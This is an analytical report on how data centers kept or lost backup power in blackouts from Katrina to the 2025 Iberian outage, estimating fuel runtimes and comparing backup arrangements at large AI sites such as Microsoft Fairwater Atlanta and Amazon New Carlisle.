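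Exchange traffic fell 33 to 70 percent, far too soon for any generator to have run out of fuel, and most of the fall was lost demand. According to emergenCITY, gaming and business traffic nearly disappeared, while traffic from content delivery networks (which keep copies of popular material close to users) and international transit fell least. Transit traffic that only passes through Spain or Portugal doesn't depend on local users, so its smaller fall is good evidence that the central equipment still had power.

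Hours into the blackout, the diesel generators in one large data center began to fail, and parts of the building lost power. Traffic fell a second time, and many networks lost their connections to an exchange's route server, a machine the exchange's members use to share their routes. This partial failure disrupted global routing more than the blackout of two countries had.

When a home loses power, its provider's routers may still be running on batteries and announcing the same addresses, so other networks have no new routes to learn. But if a building full of routers loses power, every network that connected there has to find another path and announce the change. In line with this, Aben and de Kock found no unusual volume of routing updates when the grid failed.

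The researchers did not name the building. Beck Peccoz (2025), in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk on behalf of the Spanish exchange operator ESpanix, lists the main data centers among the services that kept going, "with one notable exception". The building in Hohlfeld's study, Beck Peccoz's exception and M247's site in Madrid may all be the same place, so the public record contains between one and three failures at large data centers.

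According to Converge Digest, DE-CIX said at the time that its infrastructure had stayed fully operational, although traffic at its Madrid exchange had fallen to about a quarter of the usual level. That can be true even if a generator failure cut off some of the exchange's members, since their routers may be in different rooms or buildings from the exchange's equipment. An exchange's statement that it stayed up is therefore weak evidence that the buildings it rents space in kept power.

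Routing data also contain hints that some smaller sites ran out of backup power. Aben and de Kock found that some blocks of addresses vanished when the grid failed, some never changed, and some had trouble only hours later, perhaps because batteries or fuel had run out. benjojo (2025), who monitors the global routing table, counted about 5,000 blocks missing after the collapse and about 10,000 at the low point. These counts can't be converted into a number of data centers, because a missing block may have belonged to an office or a telephone exchange.

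### Finding diesel with the phones down

Beck Peccoz said refuelling was so hard that day because filling stations had no power for their pumps and tanker trucks were stuck in traffic jams after the traffic lights went out. Small data centers and mobile networks went down over the following hours. Mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four.

The loss of the phones matters for any site that counts on deliveries. An operator with 12 hours of fuel might reasonably wait a few hours to see whether the grid comes back before ordering more. On 28 April, an operator who waited past about 4:30 p.m. could probably no longer call the supplier. ESpanix had a satellite phone for emergencies, but it was useless because everyone it might have called was offline. One of its members kept two sites in touch by typing messages over the connection used to manage its routers. Some customers of Nixval's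 data center in Valencia drove there to check that their services were still running.

One tanker, carrying fuel for a public water company's control center, got through with a police escort. In Portugal, a telecom operator had to ask the civil protection authorities for help refuelling its generators, which its representative called "not practical at all", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency*. Governments have an obvious reason to help both services. José Luis Herrero, who runs the Spanish data center company Walhalla, described the coordination between the authorities and the electricity suppliers as "zero".

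The staff of a small Madrid data center with a single generator drained fuel from their own cars to keep it running, and had 20 minutes of fuel left when the grid came back. This works only at a very small site. Ten diesel cars with 25 liters each would supply 250 liters, enough to run a 100 kW load for about nine hours at the burn rate used earlier, but a 10 MW load for less than six minutes.

The weather was dry, the roads were intact and the blackout ended within a day, but ordinary deliveries still seem to have largely stopped on the first afternoon. In a regional blackout, it is safer to assume that no fuel will arrive on the first day unless the operator has an arrangement that works without phones.

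### Would a site with 12 hours of fuel have gone dark?

Shreedhar and colleagues count a building as offline only if the blackout lasts longer than its batteries and fuel. Since operators don't publish their fuel stocks, the study uses three levels of backup: 15 minutes for batteries alone, 12 hours for the industry minimum, and 48 hours for a large reserve.

The results depend heavily on how much backup power the buildings have. In one simulated split of the European grid, the buildings that lose power hold 52 percent of the continent's exchange sites, counting an exchange once for each building it operates from. If every building has 12 hours of fuel, all of these sites go offline at the twelfth hour. If a quarter of the buildings have 48 hours instead, a 16-hour blackout takes 39 percent of the continent's sites offline. If half of the buildings have only batteries, 26 percent of the continent's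 sites are already offline after two hours.

The exchanges in Hohlfeld's study kept carrying traffic during the Iberian blackout, and eight data center operators reported no interruption. Under the 12-hour rule, all 13 exchanges operating only from Spain would have gone down, and the six operating only from Portugal would have been right at the limit. Shreedhar and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat the 12-hour minimum as the pessimistic end of the range. But in their introduction they conclude, without that qualification, that a Spanish site with only the required fuel and no deliveries would have lost power four hours before the grid returned.

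The four hours are the 16-hour outage minus 12 hours of fuel. But the 16 hours (more exactly, 15 hours and 27 minutes) ended when the last substation was live, and many customers had power long before that. The published figures put supply at 50 percent of demand at 23:32, 87 percent at 04:00 and nearly all of it by 07:00. If supply rose steadily between those times, about 58 percent of demand would have had power again at 00:33, when 12 hours of fuel would have run out. If sites with 12 hours of fuel were spread across the country in the same way as demand, about four in ten would have lost power, for an average of 2.7 hours, and a few would have lost it for more than six.

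This calculation is rough. Power Technology puts the share restored by late Monday at 61 percent, which would mean fewer dark sites. Data centers also cluster around Madrid, where published times for the return of power differ. ESpanix got power back around midnight. A site reconnected then would have had about half an hour of fuel left, and one reconnected at the government's time of 00:30 would have had three minutes.

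The load makes an even bigger difference, since the 12-hour minimum assumes the design load. With the Cummins fuel figures used earlier, the same tank lasts 15.8 hours at three-quarters load, enough to get past 04:00, and 20.7 hours at half load, enough to get past 07:00. Starting with less fuel offsets some of this gain, and at three-quarters load a tank that is three-quarters full lasts just under 12 hours.

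The inference therefore holds for a site near full load in one of the last areas to be reconnected. It is too pessimistic for a typical site with the minimum amount of fuel, and even more so for large commercial sites if the Barcelona site's 45 hours is close to normal. It is much more accurate for small data centers, since the one in Madrid came within 20 minutes of running out even with its employees' fuel.

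The rule is too optimistic about engines because it assumes they run until the fuel is gone. Under this rule, a site with 12 hours of diesel would not have lost power before 00:33, but M247's site in Madrid was down by about 18:00.

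## Checking the estimate: outages that lasted days or weeks

Few of the data centers known to have shut down in long blackouts had burned all their stored diesel. More often, floodwater cut the engines off from fuel still in the building, and some sites failed in the first hours because equipment didn't switch over to backup power. Small sites kept running for weeks if trucks, boats or people on foot could deliver fuel. Without deliveries, stored fuel divided by burn rate therefore gives a site's maximum running time, and the actual time can be much shorter. In 2012, one company in Lower Manhattan started with three to four days of fuel but could reach only about 17 hours' worth.

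### New Orleans, 2005

Hurricane Katrina reached the Louisiana coast early on 29 August 2005. Levees in New Orleans broke, and by the next day water was spreading through the city. The local utility restored limited power to the central business district about nine days after the storm, according to Electricity Forum's *About 850,000 still without power in US after Katrina*.

One company downtown, the domain registrar directNIC, stayed online throughout. Its servers were on the upper floors of an office tower, in an area that escaped the worst flooding. The staff kept a public blog, and Berryhill (2005, *Directnic*) copied several entries to other registrars. On the morning after the storm, the company's 750 kW generator was running at 20 percent load, down from 30 percent, and the staff were asking engineers how to make it burn less fuel. That afternoon they found some diesel, and an employee's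 uncle gave them the reserves from a large boat. By 6 p.m. they were offering $10 a gallon for a steady supply. Writing from the company that evening, Simonton (2005, *Directnic*) expected the diesel to run out in 24 to 48 hours.

The Cummins figures used earlier, scaled down to this generator, give about 15 gallons an hour at 20 percent load, or about 355 gallons a day. So the company had roughly 350 to 700 gallons left, which would fit in 7 to 13 drums. Cutting the load by a third had reduced fuel use by only about a quarter.

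*Flood Waters Can't Sink Net Link* (Johnson, 2005) reports that the staff had to give up a fuel drop on the Wednesday because they had no drums ready. The chief executive later said the company had never lost service and had secured three weeks of backup power (Netcraft, *DirectNIC stays online in New Orleans facility*). At 355 gallons a day, three weeks of fuel is one tanker load.

A second downtown company, Data Protection Services, also kept its servers running. It had a fuel supplier but no safe way to bring the fuel in, so it bought a Hummer to get through the city, according to its own account in *Disaster planning pays off for New Orleans-based company* (2005).

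Telephone exchanges provide a fuller count than these two companies. An exchange resembles a small data center, with batteries, a generator and equipment that needs cooling. In the states that the hurricane hit, 545 of 578 exchanges stayed in service, according to Converge Digest. Kwasinski, Weaver and colleagues surveyed the coast seven weeks after the storm and worked out why the other 33 had failed (*Hurricane Katrina*, 2006). All 33 belonged to BellSouth, the regional telephone company. The storm surge destroyed nine, and most of the rest lost power. About a dozen ran out of fuel even though the floodwater around them had receded quickly. Two of those were almost 100 km north of New Orleans and probably ran out because the local diesel supply broke down.

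BellSouth also seems to have planned for shorter runs than its competitors. One of its exchanges had a 3,000-gallon tank, while a Verizon exchange on the Florida coast had 8,000 gallons.

On 1 September, three days after the storm arrived, 112 BellSouth exchanges were running on generators and 17 were out of service, according to Route Fifty's *Telecom infrastructure is weak link in disasters* (2005). If each of these 129 exchanges had one well-maintained generator, the formula used earlier predicts about ten mechanical failures by then. But Kwasinski and colleagues attribute the failures to surge, flooding and lack of fuel, and none to engine wear. Either the engines did better than the formula predicts or BellSouth's technicians repaired the ones that failed.

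The company's main exchange in New Orleans, a hub for several carriers, stayed in service even though its staff had to evacuate under police escort on the Tuesday afternoon because of gunfire nearby. FBI agents occupied the building that evening. By Friday, armed convoys were bringing fuel for the generator, water for the chillers, and technicians. The generator had apparently run for more than two days with none of the company's technicians in the building.

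Fuel contracts gave less protection than their holders expected. Most generators at Verizon Wireless's cell sites had 48 to 72 hours of fuel, and the company had contracts with several suppliers to refill them. Thieves hijacked some of those suppliers, and the Mississippi State Police diverted one tanker to a hospital.

Unlike the exchanges, most internet networks that failed did so early and stayed down, with no later wave of failures as generators ran out of fuel, according to a damage report quoted in Netcraft's *Katrina knocks out 100-plus networks but few relocate*. Many were still down ten days after the storm, according to Underwood (2005), in *Katrina Network Damage Report*. There was a later wave after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when telecom buildings in Lower Manhattan began to lose power about three days later because fuel trucks couldn't reach them, as one network engineer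 recalled in a mailing-list thread that includes Peering (2005), in *Katrina*. In New Orleans, the sites in the deepest water had probably failed before they ran short of fuel, while those on higher ground needed so little that a boat or one tanker could supply them.

### Lower Manhattan, 2012

Con Edison, New York's electric utility, began shutting down parts of the grid at about 7 p.m. on 29 October 2012, before Hurricane Sandy's storm surge arrived. Data centers in Lower Manhattan switched to their generators. At about 9 p.m. the surge flooded their basements, where they kept most of their diesel. New York had restricted fuel storage after the 2001 attacks, so operators put the tanks in the basement and the generators on the roof, according to *Reliving Sandy*, from the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics.

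Internap lost the use of its fuel pumps and main tank when Hurricane Sandy flooded 75 Broad Street. In a notice to customers, quoted by Ozols (2012) in *Flood affecting US east coast communication facilities?*, Internap estimated that the fuel near the generators would last 5 to 7 hours. The site was down by about 4 a.m. Internap had it running again on 31 October, with more than 40 hours of fuel on site and a second truck waiting, according to its *Day 2 Sandy update* (2012).

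The other company, Peer 1, hosted the website builder Squarespace. According to a notice reproduced by Green Data Center Blog (2012), it had enough fuel for three to four days when the outage began. By 5 a.m. the staff knew the building's pumps and tanks were under water, and at 8 a.m. they expected the generators to run for at most four more hours. The generators would then have stopped by noon, 17 hours after the grid went off.

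But the tank beside Peer 1's generator on the 17th floor was still dry, and it held only about six hours of fuel for a 400 kW load. Staff, customers and building workers carried diesel up the stairs for 60 hours, first in 55-gallon drums and then in five-gallon containers. They also turned off air conditioning and let the rooms warm up. According to The Register (2012), a truck was due with 5,000 gallons, enough for a week at full load. The difficulty was getting the diesel from the street to the engine, and the carriers worried about having too few people for the night.

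At the usual 0.071 gallons per kWh, supplying 400 kW takes 28 gallons of fuel an hour, or one five-gallon container every 11 minutes. A 10 MW site would need one every 25 seconds.

Peer 1 depended on a single generator for ten days. The formula gives a well-maintained engine a 79 percent chance of lasting that long. Michael Mazzei, who managed the site, said that one clogged fuel filter could have ended the effort to keep it running. Squarespace reported no downtime. According to its *The data center diaries*, the building was still off the grid more than a week after the storm because pumping 30 feet of water out of the sub-basements had taken four days.

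Datagram, an Internet provider less than 200 yards away, went down on the first night. The surge tore its fuel tanks from their bolts, and the water destroyed the cable that carried power up the building. Its staff ran a new cable up 25 stories from a generator on the street, but the generator failed because its fuel was dirty. Some vendors were selling heating fuel as generator diesel, and Alex Reppen, the company's founder, filtered the fuel from buckets. Datagram ran on diesel for three months, or about 2,200 hours. An engine with a mean time to failure of 1,100 hours would fail twice on average in that time. At one point the company had about three generators on the street.

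Internap's other New York site, at 111 Eighth Avenue, lost power even though its fuel stayed dry. It had enough diesel for several days and expected a delivery before that ran out, according to Internap's *Sandy update* (2012). On the second night, the building's pumps stopped supplying the rooftop generators, and the site went down when its batteries ran out. Backup power in the same building had also failed during the blackout of August 2003. DrPeering's *Data Center Operations* describes the layout at that time as a roof tank of perhaps 500 gallons, refilled from two 50,000-gallon tanks underground. If the pumps stopped, a 2 MW generator at full load would empty the roof tank in three and a half hours, even with the underground tanks full.

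Data centers across the river in New Jersey had no significant problems, according to Availability Digest's *Hurricane Sandy*.

### Texas, 2021

In February 2021 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, cut off customers for nearly three consecutive days to prevent a total collapse, and at the peak it was cutting 20,000 MW of demand, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). The week tested fuel deliveries and generator starts in cold weather, without flooding.

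Every operator interviewed for DCD's *How data centers survived the Texas storm* (2021) had at least 48 hours of diesel. Most didn't need that much at once, because grid power was intermittent. Some Digital Realty sites lost it for 10 to 14 hours at a time in Houston and 6 to 12 hours in Dallas. Its other sites never lost it. Fuel ran lower where operators kept their generators running between outages. Kaiser (2021), an Equinix customer in Dallas, thought the company had left its sites on generators because they were steadier than the grid. Customers then heard that fuel there was down to 12 to 16 hours, or eight. Equinix replied that it had given regular and conservative estimates, and the sites stayed up.

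Texas had plenty of diesel, but suppliers without power couldn't pump it into trucks. Ice also kept all trucks off the roads for days in many parts of the state, according to Data Center Knowledge. One operator ran its whole Texas capacity on generators for two days. No local supplier would guarantee it a delivery time, so it bought diesel from outside the state. Digital Realty's supplier, which had promised a truck within 24 hours, sent a convoy from Louisiana that arrived shortly before the deadline. Later trucks drove toward Dallas at about five miles an hour.

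With roads closed, a site with 48 hours of fuel would have had to reduce its load or shut down during a continuous three-day outage. Two sites kept enough fuel on site to avoid depending on the roads. Netrality's building in Houston held 65,000 gallons, which the company said would last 7 to 10 days. That implies a facility load of only about 4 to 5.5 MW at the usual burn rate. TRG Datacenters topped up its tanks, parked a reserve tanker on site and ran on generators from 14 to 19 February by choice, partly to relieve the grid, according to its *100% Uptime During Storm Uri*. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, federal orders let grid operators require data centers to run on their generators, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026).

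The sites known to have failed did so too early to have run out of fuel. Availity, a health care technology company, lost its systems when its data center provider failed to switch to backup power, according to DCD's *Texas data center outages knock out Greyhound, Availity, Cali Medical Association*. The outage lasted 11 hours. California's Medicaid systems went down at about 2 a.m. on 15 February, near the start of the cuts, after a power failure at an IBM data center in Dallas, and returned more than two days later, according to TechTarget. The city of Austin's data center was offline for most of that day, according to Data Center Frontier's *Texas Data Centers Rely on Generators Amid Power Emergency*.

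The cold caused some of the failed starts. At some sites, diesel gelled because the operators had not treated it for low temperatures. Starting batteries also fail in extreme cold. Either problem can affect every engine at a site at once.

The Texas Advanced Computing Center, a university supercomputing site, has no diesel generators. The grid operator kept it connected as critical infrastructure, but the center's managers cut its load from about 6 MW to less than 1 MW for most of the week to help the grid. They couldn't switch everything off, because a pump had to keep water moving through the cooling pipes so they wouldn't freeze and burst. A site that has stopped computing may therefore still need some power in cold weather to protect its cooling system.

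### Porto Alegre, 2024

In May 2024, floods in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul took 21 of the 35 known data centers in its capital, Porto Alegre, offline. Bertholdo, Paredes and colleagues reconstructed the events from operators' records and network measurements in *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications* (2025). Tax reductions had drawn several data centers to a district beside the river, which stayed above flood level for about a month, far longer than any site's fuel would have lasted without deliveries.

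The large sites failed within days. A site run by the region's main telephone company shut down on 4 May, after the company had moved 80 percent of its operations to another site on higher ground. Scala, a Tier III site, stopped on 6 May after three days on generators. The state government's data center shut down the same day. Officials had turned off a nearby pumping station to reduce the risk of electric shock to residents, and the water then damaged the site's electrical systems and generators. Its main systems stayed offline for more than 11 days, as did online identity checks and tax processing.

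How long the others lasted depended on access for fuel deliveries. A BRDigital data center 600 meters from the river received fuel by boat and kept operating. Operators of sites on high floors, which mostly served radio and mobile networks, moved fuel by boat, by crane and by hand up the stairs, but gave up after about a week.

Some computers had power but no network connection. The national research network's hub in the city was in a university data center that the flood never reached. On 2 May, the hub lost all four of its long-distance circuits for 11 hours because landslides hit the mountain route they shared. Rescuers also cut overhead cables to let boats and tall trucks through. The university site still counts as running for those 11 hours, although nobody outside the region could reach it.

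Bertholdo and colleagues recommend keeping a backup data center 30 km away, preferably on higher ground. That would have helped in Porto Alegre, but in a blackout like the Iberian one, the second site would have lost grid power too.

### Months on generators

Where deliveries and repairs continue, generators can power a site for months. Lebanon's grid fails so often that most of the country's Internet infrastructure runs mainly on generators (Mitchell, 2025, *Spain Power Outage Uncovers Limitations of Region's Internet Resilience*). In 2022 the Internet Society's Lebanese chapter estimated that one day without Internet would cost the economy as much as six months of diesel for the transmission stations. At that ratio, even expensive fuel is worth buying if someone can deliver it.

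Puerto Rico lost its entire grid when Hurricane Maria struck on 20 September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. The day after the storm, about 95 percent of the island's cell sites were out of service. An engine that ran for all 11 months would run for about 8,000 hours. By the figures used earlier, it would need about 32 oil changes and break down about seven times, so an operator would need a mechanic, a stock of parts and at least one spare engine.

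In South Africa and Ukraine, the grid usually returned every day. South Africa's scheduled cuts typically lasted two to four hours each and could add up to about ten hours a day in 2023, the worst year. A 10 MW site running its generators for eight hours a day would burn about 5,700 gallons daily, less than one tanker load, and its staff could refill the tanks and service the engines while the grid was up. But the engines would reach the 200 hours a year of a standby rating in 25 days and the 1,100-hour mean time to failure in four and a half months.

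Since October 2022, Russian attacks on Ukraine's power stations and substations have led to similar rationing, with longer blackouts after the heaviest strikes. Shreedhar and colleagues list Ukraine's outages among the four grid events that left some customers without power for more than 12 hours. A Ukrainian operator therefore has to burn fuel during scheduled cuts and still keep enough for an unscheduled one that lasts days.

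The smallest sites need very little fuel. *Katrina response, private and public* (Brunner-Williams, 2010) reports that after the January 2010 earthquake, Haiti's Internet exchange received 270 gallons of diesel from the United States and 100 from the Dominican Republic. With the exchange's batteries, that was enough for about four days, which implies a load of at most about 50 kW. The most recent long run at a large site, described earlier, is Microsoft's week on generators at Leesburg in June 2025, when fuel supplies were normal.

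### What the record leaves out

The best-known cases were narrow escapes. Many people photographed and wrote about the diesel carriers at 75 Broad Street, while the operators of a site that ran for a week on a full tank had little to report. Operators also publicize success. Nine companies confirmed to Data Center Dynamics that they had stayed up during the Texas storm, according to its article *Evoque, Equinix, DataBank and more weather Texas storm*. Failures mostly came to light through customers. Greyhound couldn't sell bus tickets and blamed power outages at its data centers in Texas, while Data Center Knowledge could not identify the operators whose cooling or backup systems had malfunctioned. "Nobody wants to say 'we're this close,'" Anthony Froelich of the Texas operator FiberTown said of dwindling fuel.

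Even reports made at the time can conflict. Peer 1 was running at 75 Broad Street when the network company Zayo told its customers that the building had effectively "gone dark", according to *75 Broad* (2012), a mailing-list discussion. Zayo had not been able to get into the building.

Only two of the cases include a count of all the sites. In Porto Alegre, 60 percent of the known data centers went offline, and after Katrina, 6 percent of the telephone exchanges did. The Porto Alegre rate is too high for a blackout without a flood. The Katrina rate is too low for the places that lost power, because it includes many exchanges in parts of the affected states that the storm barely touched.

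The table groups the cases by what mainly ended or threatened operation. Some fit more than one group. Peer 1, for example, had to carry fuel upstairs only because water had reached the basement.

| Limit | Site | Time without normal grid power | Fuel at the start | Deliveries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | About a dozen BellSouth exchanges, 2005 | Days to weeks | Not published | Blocked or unavailable | Went down |
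| Fuel | directNIC, New Orleans, 2005 | About nine days | 24 to 48 hours left on day two | By boat, then others | Stayed up |
| Fuel | Digital Realty, Texas, 2021 | 6 to 14 hours at a time | At least 48 hours | Slow, from other states | Stayed up |
| Engine or fuel system | Internap, 111 Eighth Avenue, 2012 | Not published | Several days | Expected | Pumps failed on the second night |
| Engine or switchgear | Availity's provider, Texas, 2021 | Not published | Not published | Not needed | Down for 11 hours after a failed transfer |
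| Water | Internap, 75 Broad Street, 2012 | More than a week | 5 to 7 hours above the flood | By truck after about a day | Down overnight, back on 31 October |
| Water | Datagram, New York, 2012 | Three months | Tanks torn loose | Some of it dirty | Down on the first night, later ran on street generators |
| Water | State data center, Porto Alegre, 2024 | Not published | Not published | Not the limit | Main systems down for more than 11 days |
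| Access | Peer 1, New York, 2012 | More than a week | 3 to 4 days, mostly under water | By truck, then by hand | Stayed up |
| Access | BellSouth main exchange, New Orleans, 2005 | About nine days | Not published | Armed convoys | Stayed up |
| Access | BRDigital, Porto Alegre, 2024 | Not published | Not published | By boat | Stayed up |
| Access | High-floor sites, Porto Alegre, 2024 | More than a week | Not published | By boat, crane and stairs | Shut down after about a week |
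| Network | Research network hub, Porto Alegre, 2024 | None reported | Not needed | Not needed | Had power but no outside link for 11 hours |

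## Which AI data centers have backup power

Nearly all the large data centers that kept running through past blackouts used diesel generators. The largest AI sites vary more. Amazon and Google are installing hundreds of diesel generators at single campuses, and several AI companies run gas turbines on site. Microsoft says the AI chips at its Fairwater site near Atlanta can do without generators or a UPS. With neither, the chips would stop within seconds of a grid failure.

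### Why an AI site might go without generators

A training run can survive a power cut because the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint to storage. The checkpoint contains the model's parameters and the other values needed to resume. After a failure, the operator reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats only the work done since. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) describes this as a widely used way to recover from failures in pre-training, the long first stage of training a model. In a cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips, parts fail so often that the operator would need checkpoints even without power cuts.

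If a cluster saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden power cut destroys half an hour of work on average, and the restart takes more time. *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (2026) models AI sites that cut their load when the grid is short of power and shut down only at checkpoints, so they lose no progress. A blackout, however, can come between checkpoints. A few minutes of UPS battery might leave time to save a last one, so a site without a UPS loses somewhat more in each outage.

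*Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026) describes pausing and restarting a training run as often undesirable and costly for AI companies. It also lists inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, among the workloads that need very reliable power. Checkpoints don't help a user whose request fails, so a site that mostly serves users needs backup power about as much as an ordinary cloud site does, unless another site can take over its traffic.

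Backup generators would be a small expense relative to the total cost of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates the site's IT load at 636 MW and its total cost at $24.1 billion. With a PUE of 1.2, the facility load is about 760 MW. Supplying that load would take about 280 diesel generators of 2.75 MW each, not counting spares. At the $1,000 per kilowatt that Latitude Media gives for diesel generators, they would cost about $760 million, or 3 percent of the total.

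Backup generators would rarely run. Thomas estimates in *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey from the energy data company Cleanview, that an AI data center brings in $10 million to $12 million of revenue a year for each megawatt. At $11 million, a 636 MW site brings in about $7 billion a year, or $800,000 an hour. Losing grid power for nine hours in an average year would cost it about $7 million a year, and generators that prevented the whole loss would take more than a century to pay for themselves. Even if the site lost ten hours of work for each hour without power, they would take 11 years, by which time the chips would be obsolete.

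On the same figures, opening 40 days late costs as much as all the generators. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, that for power supplies in general, speed of construction mattered more than the price of electricity once they counted the value of the computing gained by opening earlier. Diesel generators are easier to obtain than gas turbines, for which they report quoted waits of four to seven years. Still, a manufacturer has to build hundreds of large engines, and the operator has to get an air permit, wire the engines in and test them.

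This reasoning depends on outages being short. A week without power would cost the same site about $134 million, so the generators would pay for themselves after about six such weeks, far more than most American sites could expect over the equipment's life.

### Fairwater Atlanta

Microsoft announced the site, in Fayetteville, Georgia, on 12 November 2025. According to *Infinite scale*, Microsoft chose the location for its resilient grid supply and can therefore "forgo traditional resiliency approaches for the GPU fleet". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips.) These approaches include on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution, in which each server has two power cables on separate paths. Microsoft says the benefits are lower costs for customers and a faster opening.

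Microsoft describes the site as "capable of achieving 4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means that power is available 99.99 percent of the time, and three nines means 99.9 percent. Microsoft therefore expects the site to be without power for about 53 minutes in an average year, for the price of a supply that would be out for 8 hours 46 minutes.

Microsoft's phrase "capable of achieving" is a weaker claim than a record. By Epoch AI's dates, the first two buildings had been running for about a month when Microsoft made the announcement. An average of 53 minutes without power a year could also mean many years with no outage, followed by one that lasts all day. A blackout as long as Spain's in 2025 would equal more than 17 years of downtime at that average.

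Short voltage dips may also stop the chips. The Virginia dips of July 2024 lasted at least twice as long as a server's capacitors can keep it running. GPUs without a UPS might have shut down, even though the utility would probably have recorded no outage.

Microsoft has some energy storage on site, but says it is for smoothing the power swings of large training jobs. According to the checkpointing study, NERC measured a 50 MW block of a 200 MW training site whose load changed by almost half the block's rating in about a quarter of a second (1.9 times its rating per second). Absorbing such a swing takes only seconds' worth of stored energy. Microsoft's storage might bridge a dip in grid power, but the company gives no capacity, and nothing suggests that it could carry the site through an outage.

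The announcement covers only the GPUs and does not mention backup for storage, network equipment or cooling. Storage matters most because it holds the checkpoints, and after the London outage the storage machines needed hours to recover. Protecting them would be cheap. Assuming storage and networking drew 5 percent of the IT load, 12 generators of 2.75 MW could power both. Cooling matters less here than at other liquid-cooled sites because, without a UPS, the chips would stop along with the pumps. Each rack draws about 140 kW and would overheat quickly if its chips kept computing after the pumps stopped.

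Epoch AI's figure of 636 MW for the Atlanta site covers four buildings that the developer QTS built for Microsoft and that OpenAI probably uses for training. The first two, with 321 MW, opened in October 2025, and the other two in June 2026. Microsoft's statement came before the second pair opened and does not mention individual buildings. Epoch AI estimated the load from satellite and drone images, company statements and the likely type of chip. According to its *Methodology*, such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which gives a range of 450 to 890 MW. Even at 450 MW, Atlanta would be one of the larger AI sites in the world.

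Microsoft's approach to backup power varies by site. At its sister site in Mount Pleasant, which Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) puts at 369 MW, backup generators were already in place beside the first building in September 2025. Overhead images don't show how many there are, or whether they power the chips or only the supporting equipment.

### Spotting generators from outside

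Few operators publish their backup capacity, so outsiders rely on satellite images and air permits. Epoch AI's analysts look in the images for rectangular units in a row along the side of a building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. They then check the air permit, which normally lists the number and size of the engines. At most data centers, operators size the generators to carry the full peak load, so total generator capacity is a fair guide to that load. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is "increasingly true of the largest AI data centers", but it doesn't say how many sites that includes.

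Images from above don't show whether a generator powers the whole building or only its pumps and offices, how much diesel the tanks hold, or whether there are batteries inside. Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. It puts the combined IT load of the directory's 96 sites at 15.1 GW, and Fairwater Atlanta accounts for about 4 percent of that.

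### Sites with generators or turbines

The largest site in the directory, Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a full set of diesel generators. It runs Amazon's AI chips for the developer Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts its IT load at 1,037 MW, rising to 1,925 MW in 2028. A permit for one of the site's two campuses, in the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Decision* (2025), lists 234 main generators of 2,750 kW each, or 644 MW in all. Each generator has a 6,500-gallon tank. At 0.071 gallons per kWh, a generator at full load burns 195 gallons an hour, so a full tank lasts 33 hours. Nine bulk tanks of 12,000 gallons each would add a little over two hours for all 234.

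According to ABC57's *The Real Story*, Amazon has applied for permits for 911 generators across both campuses. If the mix of sizes is the same as in the first permit, they could produce about 2,400 MW, slightly more than the 2,300 MW that the finished site would draw at a PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI estimated the load partly from the generator permits, so the close match is weaker evidence than it would be if the two figures were independent.

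The New Carlisle tanks may last longer than 33 hours if the site runs below full power, though AI sites run closer to full power than many others. Newkirk and colleagues report that servers average 70 to 80 percent of their rated power during training, for months at a time. At 70 percent load, the tanks would last about 46 hours.

Google's campus in Fort Wayne, Indiana, has a similar design. Its developer, Hatchworks, has a permit for 174 diesel generators with about 525 MW of capacity and 179 tanks holding 1,074,000 gallons, according to *Petition to Object to Title V Operating Permit No. T003-47378-00530* (Koczan, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026). That much fuel would last about 29 hours at full load. The petitioners are local residents who want the federal environmental regulator to reject the permit, but the capacity and tank figures are what the state authorized. The permit doesn't distinguish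 AI from other computing.

The permit also shows why generators can slow a project down. Residents were filing objections by September 2025. The state approved 140 of the 174 engines in April 2026 and reissued the decision in June, and the petition followed in July. The state puts the site's potential nitrogen oxide emissions at 249.22 tons a year. At 250 tons, the developer would have faced a much longer review.

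In August 2026 the NC Department of Environmental Quality (2026) permitted 588 emergency engines at Amazon's planned campus in Hamlet, North Carolina. An earlier draft of the permit included one 12,000-gallon bulk tank at each of 21 buildings, according to Inside Climate News' *Inside the Secretive Deal for a $10 Billion Data Center*. If the engines are as large as those at New Carlisle, the 28 at each building would empty a tank of that size in about two hours, so each engine presumably has its own tank as well.

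The utility Duke Energy will run another 57 diesel generators as the campus's main source of power for less than a year, until a new transmission line reaches Hamlet, according to S&P Global. At the failure rate used earlier, each engine would break down about five times in eight months of continuous running.

The table compares these sites with others from Epoch AI's directory, using its estimates of IT load. The permits list tank volumes but not runtimes, so the runtimes are calculated with the fuel formula, assuming full tanks and full load.

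| Site | IT load | Generators, turbines or batteries | Fuel on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 644 MW of diesel at one of two campuses | About 33 hours |
| xAI Colossus 2, near Memphis | 946 MW | Gas turbines, 1,498 MW shared with Colossus 1 | Pipeline |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Gas turbines, 360 MW | Pipeline |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | None for the AI chips | None for the AI chips |
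| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 471 MW | 200 MW gas plant and batteries for some buildings | Pipeline |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | Diesel, capacity unknown | Unknown |
| Google Fort Wayne, Indiana | Unknown | 525 MW of diesel permitted | About 29 hours |
| Amazon Hamlet, North Carolina | Planned | 588 diesel engines permitted | Unknown |

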